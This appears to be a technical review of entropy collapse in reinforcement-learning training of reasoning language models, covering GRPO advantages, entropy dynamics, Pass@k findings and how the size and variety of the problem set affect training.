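# Problem-set diversity and online data augmentation against entropy collapse in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

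## Training on checkable problems and the loss of entropy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics with a known final answer and code with unit tests. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a learning rule makes the right attempts more probable. Nobody has to grade the attempts or write worked solutions. OpenAI's o1 was among the first large applications of the method, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 prompted many public efforts to reproduce and extend it.

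In many RLVR runs, the model's attempts at a given problem become more alike, its uncertainty about what to write next falls towards zero, and its accuracy stops rising at about the same time. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It hurts training because RLVR learns from differences among the model's attempts, and there are none when the model keeps writing the same solution. Some remedies change the learning rule. Others keep the rule and change the problems, by enlarging or rewording the set or by producing new problems during training. Both kinds of work rely on the same few quantities, most of which appear in a single training step.

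### One step on one problem

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any problem, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

One checkable problem is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", stored with its answer, 24. The usual learning rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It starts by sampling a group of responses to the problem, called rollouts, from the current policy. A short program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with 24. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The six might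 have multiplied the exponents in 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 without first adding one to each.

GRPO then scores each rollout against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Every token is assigned the advantage of its response. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, so a wrong rollout's correct factorisation of 360 becomes less likely along with the slip that followed it. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages because the scale of the reward makes no difference. A real step covers hundreds of problems at once. The *DAPO* runs sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512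 problems, then made 16 gradient updates before sampling again.

The advantages depend heavily on how the group splits:

| Right rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

When all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the small standard deviation in nearly unanimous groups inflates the advantages, and a lone right answer gets an advantage more than two and a half times as large as a right answer in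 an evenly split group.

How often a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong depends on the chance p that a single rollout is right. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculated that 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer at p = 0.10, and 92.3% contain none at p = 0.01. By symmetry, 92.3% of groups contain only right answers at p = 0.99. A problem is therefore useful only while success on it is uncertain, and on a fixed set that period eventually ends. *DAPO* reported that the share of problems on which every rollout was right grew steadily.

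### Policy entropy and clipping

Entropy puts a number on the policy's uncertainty. At one position in a response it is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens a, and the logarithm is natural. If four tokens are equally likely, H = log 4 = 1.39. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.17. If one token is certain, H is 0. The exponential of H acts as an effective number of choices, 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in a response, over responses and over problems.

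Most tokens in a mathematical solution are almost determined by the text before them, so this average starts low. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a GRPO run in which it began at about 0.25 and fell almost to zero, with the sharp drop inside the first 50 steps. Zhou notes that sharpening is desirable when the favoured solution is right. It becomes a problem when the policy settles before training has sampled the alternatives often enough to show whether they work. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that the further entropy fell, the worse the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

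Clipping, a feature of GRPO's learning rule, makes the fall in entropy worse. GRPO usually takes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so it limits how far each token's probability can move. It computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push further once the ratio rises above 1 + ε or falls below 1 − ε, with ε usually 0.2. Because the limit is proportional, it restricts increases more for unlikely tokens. In a rewarded rollout, a token at 0.01 can climb to 0.012 before the incentive disappears, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clip-Higher, which *DAPO* introduced, raises only the upper bound, from 1.2 to 1.28, and so gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. When it was added to the recipe, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose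 from 36% to 38%. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on unusually long training runs, adopted Clip-Higher for the same purpose. Xu and colleagues found that updates stopped at the upper bound were mostly ones that would have raised entropy, which explains why Clip-Higher works. But clipping cannot be the main cause of the collapse, because entropy fell along nearly the same curve when they ran a variant with a single update per batch, where the ratio stays at 1 and clipping never applies.

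### Accuracy bought with entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how regular the pattern is across 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. They trained the models on mathematics and code, with no term in the objective to maintain entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and over 93%.

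Validation accuracy R and policy entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the curve predicts a ceiling of b − a. Suppose a is 40 points and b is 80. The curve then predicts an accuracy of 28.6% at an entropy of 0.25, 37.9% at 0.05, and 40% at zero, so only about two points are left to gain once entropy has fallen to 0.05.

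The forecasts are better evidence than the fit, which alone would prove little because it is easy to find a smooth curve through two quantities that both drift in one direction. From the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Replacing GRPO with RLOO or PRIME, two other learning rules, left a and b unchanged, but the training data did affect them. If that holds generally, the ceiling depends much more on the model and the training problems than on how one computes the advantage, which is a decent reason to work on the problems.

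The paper calls the relation "not arguably universal". Other groups saw different entropy patterns when they started from different models or trained partly on responses that the policy had not written. The curve also describes runs without intervention. Runs with the paper's remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain the tokens that lower entropy most, ended with better performance than plain GRPO. A summary box in the paper misprints the formula as R = −a exp(H + b), which at zero entropy does not give the b − a stated in the same box. The paper that introduced SvS (Self-play with Variational problem Synthesis, in which the policy rewrites hard problems from its own correct solutions) repeats the error.

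### Many attempts instead of one

Accuracy so far has meant Pass@1, the chance that one sampled response is right. Papers often estimate it by averaging over n samples per problem and then write Avg@n. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. To estimate it, evaluators draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c right ones, and compute

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that contain no right response. With n = 64, c = 2 and k = 32 it comes to (32 × 31)/(64 × 63), or 0.246, so Pass@32 is about 0.75. Pass@1 on the same samples is 2/64, or 0.03. A problem that looks hopeless on one attempt can be well within reach on 32, and for this reason researchers use Pass@k at large k as a rough measure of the range of problems a model can solve at all.

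By that measure, RLVR can make a model worse. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved.

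Their own GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, again with Qwen2.5-7B, shows the two measures parting (all figures in per cent):

| Step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

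With 128 problems per batch, the policy goes through the training set about 29 times in 450 steps. Over the last 300 steps, Pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems, while test Pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

The base model's success on hard problems does not seem to come from sampling until a wrong argument happens to reach the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25. Code showed the same reversal, and guessing past a set of unit tests is close to impossible. They also tested whether lost entropy explains the whole reversal by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but still fell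 short of the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the reversal.

### What later work made of the finding

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest claim that gains in average success must come with losses on some problems. In Liu's model, the policy divides its probability among solution strategies shared by all problems, and training shifts probability towards the strategies with the best average success. If one strategy solves seven problems in ten and another solves the remaining three, moving from an even split to 99:1 in favour of the first raises Pass@1 from 50% to about 70% but lowers Pass@32 from almost 100% to about 78%. Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only route to some problems, every gain in Pass@1 lowers success on some problem. If the base model's hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the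 base model must outperform the trained model on Pass@k at large k. The curve of Cui and colleagues follows as a special case. But Liu's model keeps the strategies, and what each can solve, fixed. Training can only reweight them, so the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of solvable problems is largely an assumption.

The reward by itself does not force the narrowing either. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K with GRPO, and the trained models scored below their base models at both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. They also used checked answers to train models with evolution strategies, which perturb a model's parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score well. This raised both average Pass@1 and average Pass@32, though Pass@1 rose less than it did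 with GRPO.

Researchers still dispute whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) broke down the Pass@1 gains of 20 released models whose starting points already reasoned at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Much of the gain came from models answering before their token budget ran out, or being right more often once they finished. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 points, net of the reverse case. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% (about five) held up when Yang resampled or read them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and reports a compatible result, that training changed the distribution of outputs but left the internal representations of arithmetic errors as they were.

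Researchers agree more on where the losses occur. Zhou places them on problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but can still solve within 256 tries. Most groups of eight sampled answers to such a problem are all wrong and provide no learning signal. Updates on easier problems keep changing the shared parameters, so the model can lose the rare correct solution before training reinforces it. When Zhou held the policy close to the base model only on these problems, both Pass@1 and Pass@256 were higher than under ordinary GRPO across three training seeds.

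Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that Pass@k declines but dispute that this means the model learned nothing new. If one rollout in eight is right on a problem, estimated Pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further updates on that problem cannot raise it, but they still sharpen the policy. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable early in training, while a larger number of once-solvable problems stopped being solvable. Yang's check suggests that part of the newly solved group is sampling luck. Their intervention provides stronger evidence. When they updated only on problems with no right rollout in eight, using plain rewards of −1 so that an all-wrong group still had an effect, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even this may reflect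 probability spreading away from wrong answers more than any new skill. The harm from repetition is clearer. Between the 5th and the 20th pass over the same 7,500 or so problems, average Pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

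## Why a fixed problem set narrows the policy

A policy that can solve a problem in two sound ways usually loses one of them during training, even though a verifiable reward scores all correct answers equally. Part of this loss happens in the first updates, before any problem repeats, and part builds up as the same problems return. Adding new problems can only reduce the loss that comes from repetition.

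### One update on three routes

A language model gives every candidate token a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. From this, Cui and colleagues derived how much entropy changes in one update. In a given state, meaning a problem plus whatever the model has written so far,

change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

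where π(a) is the probability of option a, A(a) is its advantage, η is the step size, and the covariance runs over options drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the likelier options also have the larger product of probability and advantage. It rises when the unlikely options do.

The theorem assumes that each state-option pair has its own logit, so an update in one state doesn't affect any other. A real network, however, shares its parameters across all states. The theorem is also a first-order approximation in η, so it is most accurate for small steps.

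An option can be a whole solution as well as a single token. Suppose a policy has three routes to the number of divisors of 360. Route A adds one to each exponent in 2³ · 3² · 5 and multiplies. Route B lists the divisors in pairs. Route C multiplies the exponents as they stand and gets 6, which is wrong. The average reward is 0.9, and the advantages below are simply reward minus average. (GRPO would also divide all three by the standard deviation, which here has the same effect as a larger step.) Policy gradient, the family of rules to which GRPO belongs, changes each logit by η times probability times advantage. With η = 10:

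| Route | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.60 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.26 |
| C (wrong) | 0.10 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.03 |

Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.69 nats, a drop of 0.21. The theorem predicts a drop of 0.24, which is close for such a large step.

Training is meant to cause some of this fall in entropy. Removing C while keeping A and B at 2 to 1 would by itself lower entropy to 0.64. But B's probability also drops, from 0.30 to 0.26, even though B is correct, and A's lead over B grows from 2 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. Both routes have the same advantage, and A's logit rises twice as much only because A appears in twice as many rollouts. Two more steps of the same size increase the ratio to 3.0 and then 3.3. The growth slows because a correct route's advantage here equals C's remaining probability.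 Once C is gone, every advantage is zero, so the updates stop and the imbalance remains.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact law for this drift when the steps are very small:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

For A and B the right-hand side is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. Over a step of size 10 that comes to 0.3, so the ratio grows by a factor of e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, from 2 to 2.7. They conclude that a policy trained to maximise expected reward must end up on a single outcome, even if several outcomes earn the same reward. For equal rewards, their equation supports only a weaker claim. The ratio keeps growing while any wrong answers remain, but ever more slowly, and it stops changing once only right routes are left, so a policy can stop well short of a single route. Their experiments do show some severe concentration.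 On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus in the objective.

An update can also raise entropy. If the three probabilities stay the same but A, the favourite, is the wrong route and the other two are right, a step with η = 1 raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.96, because the reward moves probability away from A. The effect of an update on entropy therefore depends on whether the policy's preferred answer is right, which is one reason problem difficulty matters.

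The theory matches results from real models reasonably well, even though its first assumption is unrealistic. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one unclipped update per batch and treated each whole response as one option. The covariance followed the same curve as the entropy lost at each step, starting high and then falling but staying positive throughout. A few tokens accounted for much of the covariance. At the first step, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) tested a related first-order estimate in four settings. Until training broke down, the estimate's running total had a rank correlation of 0.756 to 0.951 with the measured entropy.

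### Rewarded tokens as the main drain on entropy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* analyses the same process token by token. If a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. A negative advantage reverses both effects. Because the policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, negative advantages mostly make those tokens less likely, while positive advantages mostly make them more likely and should therefore drive the entropy collapse.

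The test was to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems twice, once using only tokens with an advantage of zero or more, and once using only tokens with an advantage of zero or less. (All scores are in per cent. The last column averages a coding benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.)

| Training | Final entropy | Avg@64, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks |
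|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Advantages ≥ 0 only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Advantages ≤ 0 only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

Training on rewarded tokens alone produced the deepest collapse and the lowest Pass@64 in mathematics. Training on penalised tokens alone kept entropy very high but did not make the model better at finding solutions. Its Pass@64 stayed within the range of ordinary GRPO in mathematics and was at least eight points lower on the other tasks. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concludes from separate experiments that correct responses sharpen patterns the model already has, incorrect ones promote exploration, and training needs both.

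However, the sign of the advantage is a good guide only on average. In the three-route example, raising A and B without touching C takes entropy to 0.78, and lowering C without touching A and B takes it to 0.79, so the penalty lowers entropy about as much as the rewards do. When an already rare answer is penalised, most of the probability it loses goes to the most likely answer. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect on hard problems. If the right solution is unlikely, penalising a wrong one mostly raises whatever the policy prefers, right or wrong. The covariance formula covers both cases because it accounts for how likely the penalised option was.

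### Many passes over the same problems

On a fixed set, training repeats this process on every problem until its rollouts are all correct and the problem drops out of the GRPO update. The remaining signal comes from problems the policy has not mastered and from occasional errors on those it has.

Chen and colleagues tracked the change over 20 passes through the training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, with eight rollouts per problem. Groups with seven or eight correct rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while accuracy on a separate MATH test set stayed at about 72%, so what the policy learned in the last fifteen passes mostly helped with problems it had already seen.

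Meanwhile, the less favoured routes become harder to recover. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that with K rollouts per problem, a correct solution whose probability is far below 1/K will usually be missing from the group. The missing solution gets no reward, and it loses probability whenever the sampled solutions gain some. If route B has fallen to 2%, it is missing from 85% of groups of eight. Zhou described this kind of loss on hard problems, but it can also remove a second route to a problem the policy solves easily.

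d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, counted the surviving solutions directly. They built ModeBench, a collection of tasks with several right answers and a checker that reports which one the model found, for instance which of six valid colourings of a graph. Their measure is the chance that two right answers to the same problem differ:

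1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the right answers. In the three-route example it falls from 0.44 to 0.39 in one step. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for eight passes over 384 problems in each of five domains, with three different learning rules, and the measure fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Among the 128 test problems in Python, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

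They then kept the problems the same and changed which solutions the policy trained on. When the policy first found a new solution to a training problem, they stored one copy. From then on, they trained on all the stored copies equally often, alongside the ordinary updates. Across three model sizes, this raised both accuracy and the variety of correct answers compared with training without the stored copies. So a small fixed set narrows the policy when the training rule reinforces each solution in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, but other rules can avoid this.

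### How narrowing spreads between problems

The ModeBench measurements come from test problems that were not in the training set. If every state had its own logits, as the theorem assumes, training could not have changed the policy on these problems. The narrowing must therefore come from parameters that the test problems share with the training problems.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a small update. When the policy trains on solution y to problem x, the log-probability of solution y′ to another problem x′ changes by

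Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A(x, y)

where K is the dot product of two gradients, one for each solution's log-probability. If K is positive, rewarding y also makes y′ likelier. If K is negative, learning to solve x makes the policy worse at producing y′. Computing K for a large model is too expensive, so they tracked the left-hand side. They sampled four solutions per training problem from the base model and recorded how later updates changed the probability of each one.

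In a run on about 40,000 mathematics problems, updates increasingly affected problems outside the current batch and did more harm to the base model's correct solutions. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Checkpoints with more interference had larger drops in Pass@128. Interference and the drop in Pass@128 both grow with training time, so this correlation alone does not prove that one causes the other.

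In one reported case, the Qwen2.5-Math models answer some questions by writing code and others in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems at the start, so the model used code less and less as training went on, even on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate. Its performance then fell on the questions it used to solve with code.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an idealised account of how a policy can narrow. It models the policy as a mixture of fixed strategies whose weights are the same for every problem. Training eliminates every strategy with below-best average reward, and among equally good strategies, those with more initial weight grow faster. On a new problem, the policy therefore already favours the strategy that came to dominate on the old ones.

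Adding problems can even make matters worse if nobody checks the answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied label-free training, in which the policy's own majority answer counts as right. Ding starts from an earlier finding that such training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. In Ding's model the logit of problem i changes at the rate

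(η/N) · F(z_i) + η λ² · ⟨F⟩

where F(z_i) is the push of problem i towards its own majority answer, ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all N problems, and λ is the strength of their coupling through a shared parameter. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second does not. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so a shared bias, such as a preference for one particular number, has more time to take over. Above a critical N, the policy gives every problem the same answer.

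True answer keys should prevent that outcome, since no single number is correct for every problem. But training still rewards a habit that works on most problems, such as writing prose instead of code. Ding cites a result by Fan and colleagues (2026) that collapse can spread between related problems in training with answer keys. They derived it for one update and one pair of problems, so it does not show how far narrowing spreads across thousands of problems over a whole run.

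### What a new problem changes

Researchers often find that entropy stays higher when they add or replace training problems. Novelty itself would be valuable only if this happens because the policy has not concentrated on one way of solving the new problems. Entropy could also stay higher because the new problems are harder, or because average entropy is now measured over less familiar problems.

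The theory assumes separate logits for each problem, so earlier updates don't affect a new problem, and the only route it favours is the one the base model started with. Measurements on real networks contradict this, since the loss of variety on ModeBench and the retreat from code both appeared on problems outside the training set. It is more plausible that the favoured route carries over less to problems that are less like the old ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* supports this indirectly. The model's entropy over the words of the prompts fell during training, and it fell more for competition mathematics than for instruction-following prompts. But this entropy measures how predictable a problem's text is to the model, so how many ways the model would try to solve the problem is still conjecture.

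Cui and colleagues found direct evidence that difficulty affects entropy. They sorted their training problems by how often the policy solved them, and the easier groups had higher covariance, so updates on them reduced entropy more. On harder problems the policy's preferred answer is more often wrong, as in the reversed version of the three-route example. New problems are often harder for the policy than ones it has practised for many passes, so their difficulty alone would keep entropy up. Old problems that the policy still fails would do the same.

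Two experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from problem difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems that the policy got wrong when it always took the most likely next token. Entropy stayed higher than under GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, Pass@k at the largest k they tested was 72.0%, compared with 58.6% for GRPO and 67.6% for the base model. They also changed the penalty that ties the policy to its base model, so these results cannot be attributed to the choice of problems alone.

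The other experiment comes from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, the paper that introduced SvS. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and averaged its results over six competition benchmarks (in per cent):

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Second round of rollouts on the hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| SvS, with new variants of the hard problems | 27.9 | 53.1 |

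About three quarters of the gain in Pass@32 came from more practice on the old hard problems, without any new ones. Pass@1 improved only with the variants. If the result generalises, concentrating on hard problems is enough to preserve much of the range of problems the policy can solve, while new problems help it solve them reliably.

The remaining possible explanation is the way entropy is measured. Researchers usually compute policy entropy on the current training batch, as Cui and colleagues did. If a policy has an entropy of 0.05 on problems it has practised and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones, replacing half of a practised batch with unfamiliar problems raises the recorded value to 0.15 without any change in the policy. This follows from the definition, so it can affect any run that changes its training data. The simplest check is to measure entropy on a fixed set of problems outside the training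 data. Liang and colleagues did this and found that entropy on their test problems also fell more slowly when they trained on a set enlarged with rewordings, which is good evidence that the effect is not purely an artefact. The rise in entropy after they replaced the rewordings at step 300 needs the same check.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of exploration, even on fixed problems. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a label-free run in which the policy settled on wrong final answers, but mean token entropy did not show it. Pass@1 was still 16.9 points above the base model's, while Pass@32 had fallen to 4.9 points below the base model's. A policy can vary its wording and still reach the same answer every time. High entropy can also be a symptom of failure. In the unstable runs of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, entropy rose as training collapsed.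 Pass@k at large k, or the number of distinct correct solutions on problems outside the training set, comes closer to measuring what exploration is supposed to achieve.

Liang and colleagues go further and call training on limited problems the "primary cause" of entropy collapse, because the policy can earn easy rewards by repeating memorised solutions. They present this as an intuition, and their experiments show only that more varied data slows the decline. But repetition cannot have caused the early drop in the GRPO run that Xu and colleagues analysed, where most of the entropy disappeared within 50 steps. At 32 problems per step, the run had used at most 1,600 of about 17,000 problems by then, less than a tenth of one pass, so hardly any problem had been repeated. Repetition is a more plausible cause of later damage, such as the loss of Pass@256 that Chen and colleagues found between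 the 5th and 20th pass.

The claim may still hold if similar problems count as repeats. If 1,600 competition problems call for only a few dozen strategies, training reinforces the strategies the policy already uses most many times during the first pass. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' findings on interference and would explain why their 40,000 problems did not prevent the narrowing. In that case, the variety of the problems matters more than their number, which researchers can test by comparing sets of equal size that differ in variety.

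## The size and variety of a fixed problem set

The simplest remedy that acts on the problems is to start with a larger or more varied set and leave the rest of training alone. The effect of size is easy to confuse with that of repetition. For a fixed amount of training,

number of problems × passes over the set = total presentations

so shrinking the set also means repeating each problem more often.

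### Subsets of one mathematics collection

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* varies both the size and the diversity of the problem set. Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems released with *DAPO*, and on a pair of subsets at each of five sizes. They drew one subset of each pair at random. For the other, they used the model's final layer to turn each problem's text into a vector, grouped the vectors into 1,000 clusters and kept the largest clusters. The 616 problems in the smallest clustered subset come from nine clusters, so they should resemble one another more than 616 randomly chosen problems would.

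All runs used GRPO with one update per batch and the same hyperparameters. The scores below are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model had an Avg@64 of 20.4 and a Pass@64 of 68.3.

| Problems | Final entropy, random | Final entropy, clustered | Avg@64, random | Avg@64, clustered | Pass@64, random | Pass@64, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 17,000) | 0.118 | – | 44.1 | – | 74.4 | – |
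| 10,001 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| 5,031 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| 2,538 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| 1,246 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 75.1 | 72.0 |
| 616 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 41.2 | 45.1 | 71.8 | 69.6 |

Final entropy fell as the problem set shrank, mostly at the last step. Cutting the set from 17,000 problems to 1,246 lowered entropy from 0.118 to about 0.09, and halving the set again lowered it to below 0.03.

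Variety has a much smaller effect than size. At equal size, the clustered subset ended with lower entropy than the random one in every pair except the one with 5,031 problems, four of the five. The gap was never more than 0.017 and averaged less than 0.005. Each subset has only one figure, with no estimate of how much a repeated run would differ, so gaps this small could be chance. Random and clustered subsets may also differ in difficulty, which itself affects entropy. The equal-size pairs support only a weak effect, although Jin and colleagues conclude that diversity "plays a critical role" in entropy dynamics.

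Repetition is a more likely cause of the large drop at 616 problems. The identical hyperparameters suggest, but do not establish, that all runs had the same number of steps. If they did, the policy trained on each of the 616 problems about 28 times as often as on each problem in the full set. At 256 problems per batch, each problem recurred every two or three steps instead of every 66.

Final entropy fell by a factor of four or five, but average accuracy changed little. On the illustrative curve used earlier for the formula of Cui and colleagues, such a fall in entropy corresponds to a gain of about four points. Measured accuracy rose by 1.0 point with the clustered subset and fell by 2.9 with the random one. Because the formula's constants depend on the training data, these results do not contradict it. They suggest that the extra entropy lost on a small set brings little or no gain in accuracy.

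The way the runs were measured may explain part of the puzzle. The accuracy figures come from the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2025, while the entropy figures come from the end of training. If the best checkpoint came before the final drop in entropy, the columns describe two different policies. The choice of checkpoint is also noisy because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. That may be why the two runs on 616 problems differ from each other by almost four points, more than either differs from the run on the full set.

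Pass@64 fits the worry about narrowing better. It was higher after training on the random subset than on the clustered one at all five sizes, although at 10,001 and 2,538 problems the lead was only a quarter of a point, less than the 0.67 points by which a single AIME problem moves the average. Training on the full set raised Pass@64 by 6.0 points over the base model, compared with 3.5 on the random 616 and 1.3 on the clustered 616. Low entropy alone does not explain the loss in Pass@64. When Jin and colleagues kept the full set but made two updates per batch instead of one, entropy also ended at 0.023, yet Pass@64 was 73.2.

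### Training on a single problem

Average accuracy can stay high with 616 problems because very few problems are enough to produce most of the gain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on a single geometry problem raised this average to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

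To find promising problems, they first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the success rate on each varied during the run, so the method saves no computation, as they acknowledge. But the choice of problem was not critical for a large gain. Nearly every problem they tried raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, by about 30 points. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the key and one too hard for the model to solve.

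The most closely studied problem asks for a wind speed, given a formula for the pressure on a sail. The base model could usually do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, although the root is closer to 12.7. The base model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate answer, and the model can't have learned much new mathematics from this problem, yet its average accuracy on the benchmarks rose to 35.0%.

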